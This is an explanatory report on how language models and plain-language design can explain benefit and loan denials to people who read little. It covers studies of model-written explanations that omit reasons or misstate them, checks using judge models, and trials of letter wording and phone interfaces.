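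US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the technology could make complicated government decisions understandable to outsiders at a much lower cost. Benefit decisions suit this in one respect, because they mostly apply fixed criteria to large numbers of people, so a program can check each explanation against the criteria.

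Rewriting seems to help people understand official letters. *Clearer Governmental Communication* (Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman, 2024) reports a 2023 Dutch trial in which ChatGPT turned government letters into bullet points and then into easy text. Seventy-two volunteers each read three letters, some original and some simplified. They scored about 19% higher on questions about what to do next when the letter was simplified. A legal expert found the important legal information intact, though an older model had changed "decision" to "response", which could matter to someone who wants to appeal. A Dutch readability formula rated four of the six rewritten letters as harder than the originals. Volunteers read three of the six and understood all three better than the originals, so such formulas are a poor substitute for testing letters with readers.

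More recent studies found smaller gains. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people answered questions about texts on six topics, and simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues tested hospital letters on 48 people trained to play patients. The participants fully reported 45.7% of the key points after reading GPT-4's version and 38.5% after reading the original. But these percentages exclude 5 of the 72 key points, which GPT-4 had dropped. Counting them would shrink the advantage from about seven percentage points to four, if readers of the original letters had reported those five as often as the rest.

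None of these studies tested denial notices or set out to recruit people with low literacy. Beks van Raaij and colleagues recommend including more people with little education or a reading disability. The prompt also matters. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates models for use by the Dutch government. Its simplification prompt comes from the City of Amsterdam's guidelines, which call for short sentences, simple structures, the active voice and no jargon. These instructions cover only style, so an agency that used them for denial notices would need to add an instruction to keep every reason, amount and deadline.

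### A true reason that leads to a second denial

When a language model chooses the reasons in a denial letter, rather than only rewording reasons that someone else chose, it can write a clear and accurate letter and a person who follows it can still be refused again.

The family in Arunkumar's public-housing case has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, received the rules and the application and had to explain the denial in two to four sentences. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and that this ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". That is true, but the model did not mention the home, so a family that acted only on this explanation would be refused again.

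The rule behind this failure is simple. Call a reason any smallest set of facts that is enough for a denial by itself, and call the reasons R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_k. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and that the applicant may change without asking for something different. The explanation has recourse validity exactly when

C ∩ R_i ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

which means that it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it misses a reason, the applicant can change everything it mentions and the facts in the missed reason will still be enough to refuse her. If it misses none, the facts that stay the same are not enough for a denial, so some change to the cited facts must work.

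Some reasons contain more than one fact. For example, the food-assistance rules bar students who are enrolled at least half-time and meet no exemption. An explanation that cites only the enrolment still covers this reason, because changing either fact removes it. Reasons can also overlap. In rules modelled on the software-sharing site GitHub, the reasons for a denial share one fact, the person's role in a project, so giving any one complete reason is enough. In the other six sets of rules that Arunkumar examined, when a denial had two or more reasons, no single correct reason was enough in 95% to 100% of cases.

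Amina could run into the same problem if her lender replaced its points with two fixed rules, refusing anyone who had made a late repayment in the last six months or who owed other lenders more than $400. If she heard only about the late repayment, she would wait four months and be refused again because she owes $500. Under the points rule, the 20 points she regains when the late repayment stops counting make up for the debt. If there were four fixed rules and each explanation named only one, an applicant who broke all four would get four refusals before an approval.

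### What 20 models wrote

To find out how often this happens, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover US food assistance, student aid and public housing, and four decide who may do what in software systems. Twenty language models, from small downloadable ones to some of the strongest commercial ones, wrote 141,750 explanations of denials under these rules. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision. One author read a sample of 200 explanations and reached the same verdict 95% of the time.

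When a denial had several reasons, the share of explanations with recourse validity ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All five commercial models reached at least 92%. The 11 smallest models did worst on the benefit rules. In the housing cases, 99% of their explanations gave a reason that applied, but only 20% had recourse validity.

The number of separate reasons made a large difference. The table gives the average share of explanations that had recourse validity. The "reasoning" column covers four downloadable models that worked through the problem before answering.

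| Separate reasons | Smallest models | Smallest models, asked for every reason | Downloadable models, reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a denial has four or more reasons, the applicant has to change 4.5 facts on average, and even strong models leave some of those facts out. Arunkumar reran three commercial models on these cases with more time to reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose only from 76% to 78%.

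The denials are again combinations of circumstances rather than real files, so these percentages don't measure a real applicant's chance of getting a bad explanation. Only 34 of the denials have four or more reasons. The rules are simplified (food assistance covers only people living alone, for instance). Everything is in English, and a model working in Amina's language might do worse. Results are also likely to be worse if an institution has a model explain a system without showing it the rules. Gemma-4-31B, the best downloadable model in the study, fell from 97% to 58% without the rules, and from 100% to 15% on housing.

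### Asking another model to check

An agency could have a second language model review each letter. Whether this helps depends on what the agency asks the second model. Arunkumar gave three models the case, the rules and an explanation, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether the reasons were true and whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts that the explanation named and nothing else.

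AUROC measures how well such ratings separate good explanations from bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The three judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on whether the reasons were true, not much better than chance. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, which is unsurprising because most of the reasons were true. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92 on whether acting on the explanation would work, but the third judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.67.

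An agency that relied on a judge like the third would approve many useless letters without knowing it. Arunkumar could tell the judges apart only because a program had already worked out the right answers. An agency that can run its own rules as a program should therefore test any judge against them first, or have the program check the letters and use a model only to pick out the facts each letter cites.

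### Which fixes work best

Telling a model to be helpful does little to improve its explanations. When Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change, they did no better than when they wrote a short note for the agency's records. Addressing the explanation to the applicant raised recourse validity for most small models, but mainly because Arunkumar also let them write more.

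| Instruction | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the denial in a short note | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that causes the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Explain these reasons, which the system has computed | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Giving the model every reason computed by the decision system worked best, averaging 95%. Letting the model reason first came second, raising four downloadable models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. Asking for every reason is the easiest fix, since it takes one extra sentence in the instructions, but it left the smallest models between 55% and 91%. The order of the first two is less certain because Arunkumar tested them on partly different models. Combining reasoning with a request for every reason brought two models to 97% and 98%.

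Naming every reason makes the explanation longer, which is a disadvantage for people who read slowly. The smallest models included 4.6 facts on average when they had to name every reason, compared with 3.3 otherwise, and some of the extra facts were unrelated to the denial. As a shorter alternative, Arunkumar suggests telling the person that more than one reason applies.

The best fix may also remove the agency's need for a model. Once its system has computed the reasons, the agency could print one prepared sentence for each. With ten rules it would need ten sentences, and it could test all of them with people with low literacy before sending any, which it can't do if a model writes each letter afresh. A language model would still be useful for answering follow-up questions, or for drafting the ten sentences in other languages for a person to check.

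### Whether the advice works as written

Because recourse validity is only a minimum standard, Arunkumar also changed the application exactly as the explanations proposed and ran the rules again.

When the three small models had to tell people what to change, more than 80% of their explanations proposed a specific change, but only 17% to 21% of explanations proposed one that worked. Even among explanations with recourse validity, the advice worked only about 60% of the time. Models that were given the smallest working change still gave advice that worked in only 30% to 69% of explanations.

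Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and the 11 smallest models (which include those three) also wrote to the applicant directly, and their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations. They were told to explain why the request had failed, so some of the other explanations probably gave no advice rather than wrong advice. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the program had picked out the proposed changes, so these figures are less reliable than those for recourse validity.

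As noted earlier, 45% to 86% of the denials with several reasons under the benefit rules leave no route to approval, so no advice could have worked. The study did not measure whether models tell people when this is the case. An agency can compute whether a route exists, so it should not rely on a model's guess.

Arunkumar showed explanations to six language models, not to people, and asked which facts the models would change. When shown only one reason, they chose changes that covered every reason at most 4% of the time, compared with 11% to 96% when shown all the reasons. Arunkumar doesn't treat this as evidence about people, who might ask a caseworker whether anything else is wrong.

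### Reasons that the model makes up

Language models can also give reasons that played no part in the decision, or that counted in the person's favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five models write letters to people with unfavourable predictions in four datasets on credit, jobs and education. The most common error was presenting a fact in the person's favour as a reason against them. Two small models did this with more than half of the favourable facts, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For example, students who had never failed a class were told that they had "faced challenges in the past".

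These errors sound reasonable, so they are hard for a reader to catch. In the data on employees in Saudi Arabia, they also affected women more than men. Having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini treated it as a drawback in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had that much experience, so the model was right about whether the most important fact helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the person's sex from the model does not solve this, because the error comes from how the model treats years of experience.

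If a letter wrongly blamed Amina's deposits, she might stop putting money through her account and lose the points those deposits earn her. The letter could also be illegal in the United States, where the reasons in a credit notice must match the factors the lender scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the notice also must not leave out a principal reason.

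Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe one such failure in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000. The size of the loan counted most against the applicant, but the model's explanation left it out. Instead, it listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as counting against the applicant, when all three had lowered the estimated risk. The researchers had told the model to use only the facts they supplied, so careful instructions are not enough to prevent this. This is a single case with a very small model, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

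They propose three automatic checks on the finished letter. Every fact it names must be on the list the model received, each must count for or against the applicant as stated, and the most important fact must appear. If the letter fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. Gemma's explanation to the family would have passed all three, so a system with fixed rules needs a fourth check that reruns the rules to see whether changing the cited facts could reverse the denial.

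Even these checks can miss information an applicant needs. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's internal loan grade already reflects past defaults. A letter that cites the grade but not the defaults describes the scoring model accurately, but it omits the record that the applicant might want to correct.

### Helping people appeal

A language model could also help people challenge a denial. In the interviews for *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool for making sense of court judgments, people without a lawyer struggled to work out what to prepare next. About 91% of participants were willing to use an AI reader, but some worried that its explanations might not be faithful or that their documents might not be safe. One insisted that an interpretation "must pinpoint the exact line in the original judgment text". That is a good requirement for explanations of denial letters too, although someone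 who can't read the line would need a relative or caseworker to check it.

People with low literacy could ask a language model questions aloud, in their own language, as many times as they liked. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and might otherwise get no help. But they are also less able to notice when the model's answer doesn't match the denial letter. If the model gives a false reason for the denial, someone could appeal on the wrong point, and if it gives a wrong date, they could lose the right to appeal.

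US states generally let only lawyers give legal advice on a person's particular case, though anyone may pass on general information. An explanation can therefore give Amina the deadline, the phone number and the list of accepted documents, but telling her that she would probably win if she argued a certain point is legal advice. A lender would also have a conflict of interest if its chatbot advised her on how to overturn the lender's decision.

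These risks are much smaller if the model does less. The lender can take deadlines and phone numbers from fixed text and compute the reasons with its own rules. The model can then ask Amina whether she really paid late on 9 October, write down her answer and attach it to a request for human review. Questions about whether the decision was fair should go to a person who works for her, such as a legal-aid lawyer or a caseworker. Some caseworkers already use AI. Nava, a US company that builds software for government, designed a chatbot to explain programme rules to them in plain language.

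## Wording the explanation for people who read little

Whether Amina's lender uses a language model or fixed sentences, someone has to decide how the explanation should be worded. Governments have adopted several plain-language standards that could help, including New Zealand's Plain Language Act and a Canadian standard from 2025, but text that meets them may still be too hard for her. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of simpler cookie banners, defines plain German as levels B1 to B2, which are intermediate on the European scale of language skill. *SimplifyMyText* (2025), which presents a tool for rewriting text, distinguishes plain language from easy language, a simpler form for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. Amina probably needs something close to easy language.

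### Order and wording

The U.S. Department of Labor helped Rhode Island rewrite its notices denying unemployment benefits. It advises states to organise a notice around what the decision means for the person, why it happened, what she can do next and where she can get help. A reader who tires easily may stop before she reaches the next step, so it makes sense to move that step ahead of the reason. This is a judgement, since the trials described below did not compare the two orders. The procedure is then:

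1. State the decision in one short sentence.
2. Say what to do, with one step per sentence, and what the person will get if she does it.
3. Give the main reason as a fact that she can check.
4. Give the last date for acting.
5. Give a free phone number for corrections and help.

Notices should give deadlines as calendar dates. The U.S. Department of Labor tells states to write "You must appeal by July 21, 2022" instead of giving a number of days, so that people don't have to do the arithmetic. Its own model wordings don't always do this. The appeal section of the denial notice gives the due date, but the notice about benefit amounts gives only a number of days to count from the decision.

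Amounts are better than percentages for a similar reason. If the lender told Amina that her debts could rise by 60%, she would have to work out that this means $800. The evidence from responses to letters is less clear. Teodoro and Smith (2025), in *A Field Experiment to Promote Low-Income Assistance Programs*, mailed discount offers to customers of a US sewer utility and received similar numbers of inquiries whether the offers were in dollars or percentages. But those customers only had to decide whether to get in touch, while Amina needs to know the figure because she has to keep within her limit for months.

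An explanation should use only words its readers already use and call each thing by one name. Rhode Island tried its new notice on three claimants. Two did not know what "to clear this denial" meant, and the same paragraph later used "requalify for benefits" for the same thing. One understood "gross" and "net" only because she had managed a payroll, and she doubted that her employees would. Testing with three people found both problems, though it cannot show how common they are.

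The text should also fit the reader's own case. The Center for Civic Design's *Form letters that actually inform* recommends having a computer insert the right message for each person, so that readers don't have to guess which parts apply to them. A lender with a prepared sentence for each reason for denial can do this easily.

A notice can use simple words and still look formal. *The Formality Effect* (Kirkman, Larkin and colleagues, 2024) reports three field experiments in which people were up to 45% more likely to do what a government letter asked if it looked formal. In the journal article on the same research, *The formality effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023), readers trusted formal letters more and thought the request was more important, but there was no evidence that they understood the letters better. Arispe Tejada and Marino Fages (2025) reran the analysis and reproduced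 the main findings in *A Comment on "The formality effect"*. Linos told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that removing complex language doesn't have to make a letter informal. Amina's notice should therefore carry the lender's name, a date and a reference number, which may also help her tell it from a scam.

### Amina's notice, before and after

An ordinary notice to Amina might read:

> We are sorry, but after a computer assessed your application, we can't give you credit right now. The main reasons are your repayment history and your low level of deposits. You can write to us within 60 days of the date on this notice to ask us to reconsider.

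The rewritten version below assumes that the lender has promised to keep its current rule until 9 June. The lender's free phone number would follow the last line.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | We cannot lend you $200 today. |
| What to do | Ask again on 10 April or later. Until then, pay every loan on time. Do not owe other lenders more than $800. If you do both, you will get the $200. |
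| Reason | Our record shows that you paid back $60 late, on 9 October. That is why we said no. |
| Last date | This offer ends on 9 June. |
| Help | If you paid on time, call us and we will check. Call us too if you want help. |

The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which gave Colorado's sample notices grade levels of about 11 to 15, can be used to compare the two versions. Shortening the average sentence by ten words lowers the grade by 3.9, and shortening the average word by half a syllable lowers it by 5.9. In the table, each number counts as one word with as many syllables as it has when spoken, so "$200" has five.

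| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 52 | 79 |
| Sentences | 3 | 10 |
| Syllables | 96 | 107 |
| Words per sentence | 17.33 | 7.90 |
| Syllables per word | 1.846 | 1.354 |
| Grade | 13.0 | 3.5 |

The reading grade falls from first-year university to the level of a child aged about eight or nine. Shorter words account for about 60% of the drop and shorter sentences for the rest. The Department of Labor recommends aiming for grades 6 to 8, but it estimates that about one in five Americans cannot read grade 8 text, so a lender with many customers like Amina should aim lower.

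### What the grade misses

The new notice is 50% longer than the old one, which matters to slow readers, but the formula doesn't account for length. Rewriting often makes a text longer. *A simple invitation* (2025) reports that a Swedish letter inviting people to join a survey panel grew from 156 words to 176 when it was simplified with the aim of keeping all the relevant information.

The new notice's grade also depends on how one counts syllables in figures. If each figure counts as one syllable, the grade drops from 3.5 to 1.2, because the exact amounts and dates that make the notice useful then barely affect the grade.

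The grade also doesn't depend on whether the text is true or in a sensible order. If the lender printed "6 April" by mistake instead of "10 April", the grade would be the same, but Amina would apply while the late repayment still counted and be refused again. The ten sentences would also get the same grade in reverse order.

The readability formula counts syllables, which don't always reflect how hard a word is. It scores "We use your gross pay, not your net pay" below grade zero, although the Rhode Island claimant thought her employees wouldn't know the terms "gross" and "net." "October" has three syllables but is unlikely to puzzle anyone. The formula is still useful for catching long sentences before a notice goes out.

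### Stories and pictures

Short sentences may not be enough when the idea is unfamiliar. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, uses phone records and AI to estimate who is poorest. In 2024 it interviewed 67 recipients in Malawi and Kenya about this method. It first explained it with a list of facts, for example that phone companies record how long calls last and that people who make longer calls tend to spend more money each day. Most recipients, including young people in cities who were used to technology, needed several long explanations to understand the idea.

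In October 2024 GiveDirectly spent three days in Malawi revising the text with recipients and Zoe Kahn, a doctoral researcher. On the first day a local employee presented the facts with pictures. The pictures helped, but the facts were still unclear by themselves. On the second day the team added stories set in local circumstances. Understanding improved a good deal, and the stories alone worked better than the facts alone. On the third day the team tried speaking a mixture of stories and facts without pictures, because staff can't always show pictures when responding to a crisis remotely.

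GiveDirectly's final text explains how the charity selects people by comparing two neighbours. John buys small amounts of airtime and rarely uses his phone, while Mary often makes long calls to people outside the city, so GiveDirectly might decide that John is poorer and qualifies for help. People hear this text before any denial. GiveDirectly reports no controlled comparison and no count of how many people understood each version. It expects that some people will not understand the new text either.

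A story in a denial notice would need more care. John and Mary differ in several ways, so a listener can't tell which difference mattered. That may be fine for conveying the general idea, but someone who wants to reverse a decision needs to know exactly what to change. For Amina, the lender could add: "Rose paid back a loan late in October. She waited until April and then asked again. She got her loan." This story, which nobody has tested, takes 20 words and shows that waiting works. It leaves out the debt limit, so it could only supplement the instructions.

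The pictures that GiveDirectly used came from earlier research in Togo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used phone records to decide who in the country's poorest areas would get cash, and told the others by text message that they were not eligible. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed 124 people in rural villages about such uses of phone data, 32 of them specifically about privacy. Nine of the 32 had no schooling, and none had gone beyond middle school.

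In early phone interviews by Kahn and colleagues, many people struggled with the questions because they did not know what a phone company records. Some thought it kept the content of their calls. The researchers then made laminated cards showing four kinds of data, which were mobile money, calls, texts and location. The cards pictured basic phones like the ones people owned and the map of Togo that schools use. People handled, arranged and pointed to the cards as they talked. The researchers judged that the cards made the data clearer, but they did not measure understanding.

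Even with the cards, many people could not imagine how anyone might use the data for good or ill, so the researchers read four short stories aloud and asked how people felt about each. Interpreters said that the phone company "recorded" the data rather than "knew" it, because "knew" might suggest that someone there was looking through it. "Our record shows" in Amina's notice follows the same idea and also allows that the record may be wrong.

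Pictures can also affect people's feelings more than their understanding. Pervez and colleagues interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, half of whom could read no more than single letters of a finance app's privacy policy. The researchers used a language model to summarise app policies in simple words and translate the summaries into Urdu, then turned them into audio. They later added pictures of what could go wrong. For example, instead of a map pin, they showed a stranger tracking someone's home.

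Before hearing the summary, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident about installing the app. After hearing it, 86% of the men and 42% of the women felt cautious, and with the pictures these shares rose to 94% and 92%. However, the workers rated their own caution, there was no control group, and the starting figures for men add up to 109%. The pictures were deliberately alarming because the researchers wanted people to be wary of predatory apps. But a denied applicant needs to know what to do, and a frightening picture could discourage her from calling.

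Symbols can also mislead. Pervez and colleagues note that designers use a padlock to mean "secure", but people with low literacy often think it means they are not allowed in. If Amina's notice has pictures, a calendar page with 10 April circled is probably safer than an abstract sign, though the lender would need to check this with readers. *Identifying critical design elements for increasing trust in computers* (Blandin, 2021) reports that people in small UK focus groups on banking decisions preferred short plain text to charts. Those participants could rely on reading skills that Amina lacks, so her preferences may differ.

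### Whether simpler letters change what people do

Most randomised trials of official letters involve people who could claim money or who owed it. The largest gains came where readers qualified and had little to do. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) tested letters on 35,050 Californians who had not claimed a tax credit. To claim it, they only had to sign a one-page form and return it in a stamped envelope. A more attractive notice or a shorter form raised claims from 14% to 23%, and showing the possible amount in the headline of the simpler notice raised them to 31%. This is one reason to repeat the $200 in Amina's notice.

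In *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (2020), De Neve, Imbert and colleagues shortened Belgian tax letters and highlighted what to do. Compared with the usual letters, the simpler reminders raised filing among late filers by 8% and payment among late payers by as much as 23%. A simpler first bill raised on-time payment by only 0.7%. Adding a warning about penalties raised compliance further, while appeals to civic duty had no effect or reduced it.

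People who can't do what a letter asks may respond better to a smaller request. *Call first, pay later* (2022) compared a standard demand for repayment with a letter that urged people to contact the creditor. Among 3,330 debtors, the second letter brought more replies and more repayment plans. A denial letter could likewise ask someone who can't undo a late repayment to make a phone call.

A clear letter can lead people into a second denial if it encourages them to apply without telling them whether they will qualify. In *Barriers to Benefits*, McQuillan and Moore (2026) report a trial with 50,000 people in Washington State who had probably lost their jobs and had not applied for unemployment benefits. A letter explaining the programme raised applications by 1.4 percentage points compared with no letter, but raised the share who received benefits by only 0.4 points. Roughly seven in ten of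 the extra applications therefore brought no benefits, some because people did not complete the required proof that they were looking for work.

In *Navigating Medicaid*, Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025) tested messages to people who were about to lose US public health insurance unless they renewed it. Changing the written message made no difference, but following it with a phone call raised renewals by 1 percentage point. More than 20% of the addresses or phone numbers may have been wrong, and better wording would not have helped people who never received the message.

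Few trials have tested anything close to a denial notice. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Helping governments communicate more effectively* (2024) tested Nevada's letters telling people whether they qualify for unemployment benefits. In an online experiment with 2,009 people chosen to resemble the state's claimants, those who read a plain-language version scored nearly 5 percentage points higher on comprehension questions than those who read the original. Adding a new design or a friendlier tone to the plain-language version did not improve scores further. The trial measured understanding but not what people did next, and the participants could all use an online survey.

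The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs* (2019) describes another trial, in which about 44,000 people already denied US disability benefits received an extra letter about help with finding work and another 44,000 did not. The letter made no difference to appeals after a first or second denial. Among people denied by a judge, it raised appeals by about 2 percentage points. The denial notice itself stayed the same, so the trial does not show what rewriting it would achieve.

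Some denials may be easier to prevent than to explain. In a trial with US food-assistance applicants, text messages linking to a simpler page for uploading documents cut denials for missing information by 1.1 percentage points, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) denial rates due to incomplete information* (2024). The messages did not meaningfully change how many people ended up in the programme.

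None of these trials tested a rewritten denial notice and counted how many people then reapplied successfully. Amina also has a harder task than the Californians, because she has to remember a date for four months and then apply again. The lender should expect a smaller gain from the new wording than the tax-credit trial found, and may need to remind her in April.

### What to leave out

Amina's new notice leaves out her irregular deposits, the second reason in the old one. They lowered her score by 18 points, almost as much as the late repayment did, so a US lender would probably have to list them. But she can get the loan without making any more deposits, and listing them beside the instructions might make her think she has to fix them too. The lender can put the full list on a second page headed "All the reasons", along with the legal paragraphs. The Department of Labor similarly recommends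 linking to laws instead of quoting them. The second page is mainly for a caseworker or lawyer, and Amina must be able to act without reading it.

A detailed explanation can also help people cheat. GiveDirectly worried that a fuller explanation would increase the risk of fraud, and even its John and Mary story could lead someone to buy airtime in smaller amounts to look poor. A lender can limit the risk by giving exact figures only for facts it can check. Amina can't fake the date of a repayment that the lender recorded itself. She might hide a debt to a lender that doesn't report to anyone, but she could do that without knowing the $800 limit, and she is already well below it. The first page does not mention deposits, which would be easier to fake.

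The hardest conflict is between giving a clear reason and protecting privacy. When Kahn and colleagues asked people what they would not want others to know, money came up most often. Fourteen of the 32 participants mentioned shame, and nine feared others would be jealous if they seemed to be doing well. One woman had been unable to feed her family for three days and told only her brother-in-law. Seven said they would not worry if the same information went to someone far away, such as the government. GiveDirectly's recipients also worried more about neighbours learning of their poverty than about a leak to the government.

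A reassuring sentence is unlikely to solve this. In California, messages meant to reduce the stigma of claiming had no effect. In Washington State, a similar message raised applications slightly, but mainly among better-paid workers. Protecting the information seems more promising than telling people not to be ashamed of it.

The sentence about the late $60 payment is the one most likely to embarrass Amina, but she needs it if the record is wrong. The lender could print the decision, the steps and the phone number on the outside of a folded sheet and put the reason inside. She could then ask a neighbour to read her the date without showing why the lender refused her. The outside would still reveal that she had asked for a loan, so the lender should ask her when she applies whether she wants a letter at all.

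## Giving the explanation by phone, voice assistant or text message

A phone call would spare Amina the reading, and her lender already has a number for her. But Vashistha and Raza (2021) note in *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* that people have to hear a recording in order and cannot skim it like text. Someone who forgets the date given in a call needs the lender to play it again, whereas they could look at a letter again themselves. If the call begins with a menu, Amina also has to remember the choices while she picks one.

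The main field tests of phone services for people who read little concern banking, farm advice, health information and surveys, so applying their results to denials is an inference. GiveDirectly planned a closer test. After settling on its story about two neighbours, it intended to test the explanation by text message and automated call, but with people signing up for aid rather than people who had just been turned down.

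### Text, voice and pictures

*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) compared three versions of a phone banking service. The participants were 58 adults in Bangalore, India, who could read isolated words at most. Each heard a story about a sibling in another town who urgently needed money, and then had to send 400 rupees using one of the three versions: a text menu in the local language, a menu that played recordings and took spoken answers, or a menu of drawings with recorded instructions. The times and prompts in the table are averages for the people who finished.

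| Version | People who finished | Time | Prompts from the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Spoken menu | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Drawings with recorded voice | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

Nobody could use the text menu, even with encouragement. Everybody completed the task with the drawings, but slowly, partly because people were afraid that pressing a key would damage the phone. Those who understood the spoken menu were much quicker. The five who failed with it could not get a better explanation from a recording.

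The spoken menu had advantages that a lender's system would lack. A researcher listened to each answer and chose which recording to play, so there were no speech recognition errors, and somebody in the room prompted people who got stuck. But Amina's task is easier, since she mainly has to listen and remember a date.

A lender could send drawings with a recorded voice to customers who have smartphones. A call is more realistic for someone who shares a basic phone, and its wording matters as much as it does on paper. People interviewed for the same research did not understand terms such as "get balance", even in their own language, because most of them had never had a bank account. A recording should therefore use "we said no" rather than "your application was unsuccessful".

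### Why menus lose people

The interviews covered 90 people with little schooling in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. At first, 56 could not use nested menus, in which one choice leads to another list of choices. The other 34 could use them on their own phones, but 23 of these failed on a different model, which suggests that they had memorized a sequence of keys.

People who read poorly can struggle with a menu even when it has no text. In *Some Evidence for Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation*, Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues gave 60 people from low-income communities in India a nested menu without text. People who scored lower on a reading test did worse with the menu, as did people who scored lower on a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

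A smaller experiment shows how much a simpler layout can help. In *A Comparison of List vs. Hierarchical UIs on Mobile Phones* (2013), Medhi, Toyama and colleagues asked 20 adults who had never been to school to find household items, such as a water pot, among 40 pictures on a touch-screen phone. Half paged through a plain list, and half chose categories in a menu four levels deep. The list group found every item and took 25 seconds on average, while the menu group found 80% of the items and took 65.5 seconds. Some menu users seemed to guess, and others forgot how to go back after a wrong choice.

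The researchers suspect that a list is easier because people only have to remember their place on a single line. They had no comparison group of good readers, who might also have been slower with the menu. According to Knies in *Helping the Low-Literate Learn to Navigate Through User Interfaces*, the researchers advise using straight lists wherever possible and very shallow menus otherwise.

These menus were on a screen. A phone menu is probably harder to use, because the caller can't see the choices, and a spoken list of 40 items would be useless. Amina's lender can avoid this problem almost entirely, since it already knows why it is calling. It should play her explanation without first asking her to choose "loans" or "decisions", and offer a single choice at the end.

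### Speaking or pressing keys

Even one choice requires the lender to decide how she should make it. Two experiments from 2009 seem to give opposite answers.

Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, tested a farm-advice phone line with 45 farmers in Gujarat, India, most of whom had less than eight years of schooling. Half answered the system's questions by saying single words and half by pressing keys. Those who pressed keys completed 74% of their tasks, compared with 61% for those who spoke. Asked whether giving input had been difficult, 81% of those who pressed keys said no, compared with 38% of those who spoke.

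Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009), in *Speech vs. touch-tone*, found instead that speech worked clearly better than key presses for community health workers in Pakistan, both for those with low literacy and for those who read well. Stronger readers did better with either method.

The slides that Patel and colleagues presented with their paper compare these two experiments with two others, one in the United States and one in Botswana. In the Botswana study, *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* (Sharma Grover, Plauche and Barnard, 2009), people did about equally well with both methods but preferred pressing keys. The table also describes how the researchers prepared participants.

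| People | Preparation | Speech recognised correctly | Better results with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM staff, United States | None | About 80% | Keys |
| Low-literacy users, Botswana | Five-minute video | 100% (a person listened) | Neither |
| Health workers, Pakistan | Guided practice | 93% | Speech |
| Farmers, India | Spoken explanation only | 94% | Keys |

The results from Pakistan and India probably disagree because of differences in practice, since the two systems recognised speech about equally well. The Pakistani health workers completed practice tasks with an instructor, while the Indian farmers only heard a description of the service. The farmers found it unnatural to speak in single words and struggled to recover when something went wrong. They completed 42% of tasks when the system misheard them at least once, and 67% when it did not. Guided practice would help with both problems.

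Other differences may also have contributed. The farmers' tasks followed a fixed order, which suits key presses, and health workers may be more used to following procedures. Schooling also seems to matter, because farmers with eight or more years of it did slightly better with speech (81% against 73%). The four experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

People rarely get denials, so Amina will have had no practice with a denial call, and the explanation has to work the first time. Regular callers do improve. Vashistha and Raza describe Polly, a phone service in Pakistan that let people send each other funny voice recordings and attracted 165,000 users. With experience, its users answered menus faster and made fewer mistakes.

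That seems to favour pressing keys, and Vashistha and Raza report that this became the standard for phone services in poorer countries. But the farmers had called the service themselves. Most used a landline in a quiet office, and those who pressed keys on a mobile wore a headset so that they could see the keypad. Amina would receive a call on a mobile phone held to her ear, where she could not see the keypad.

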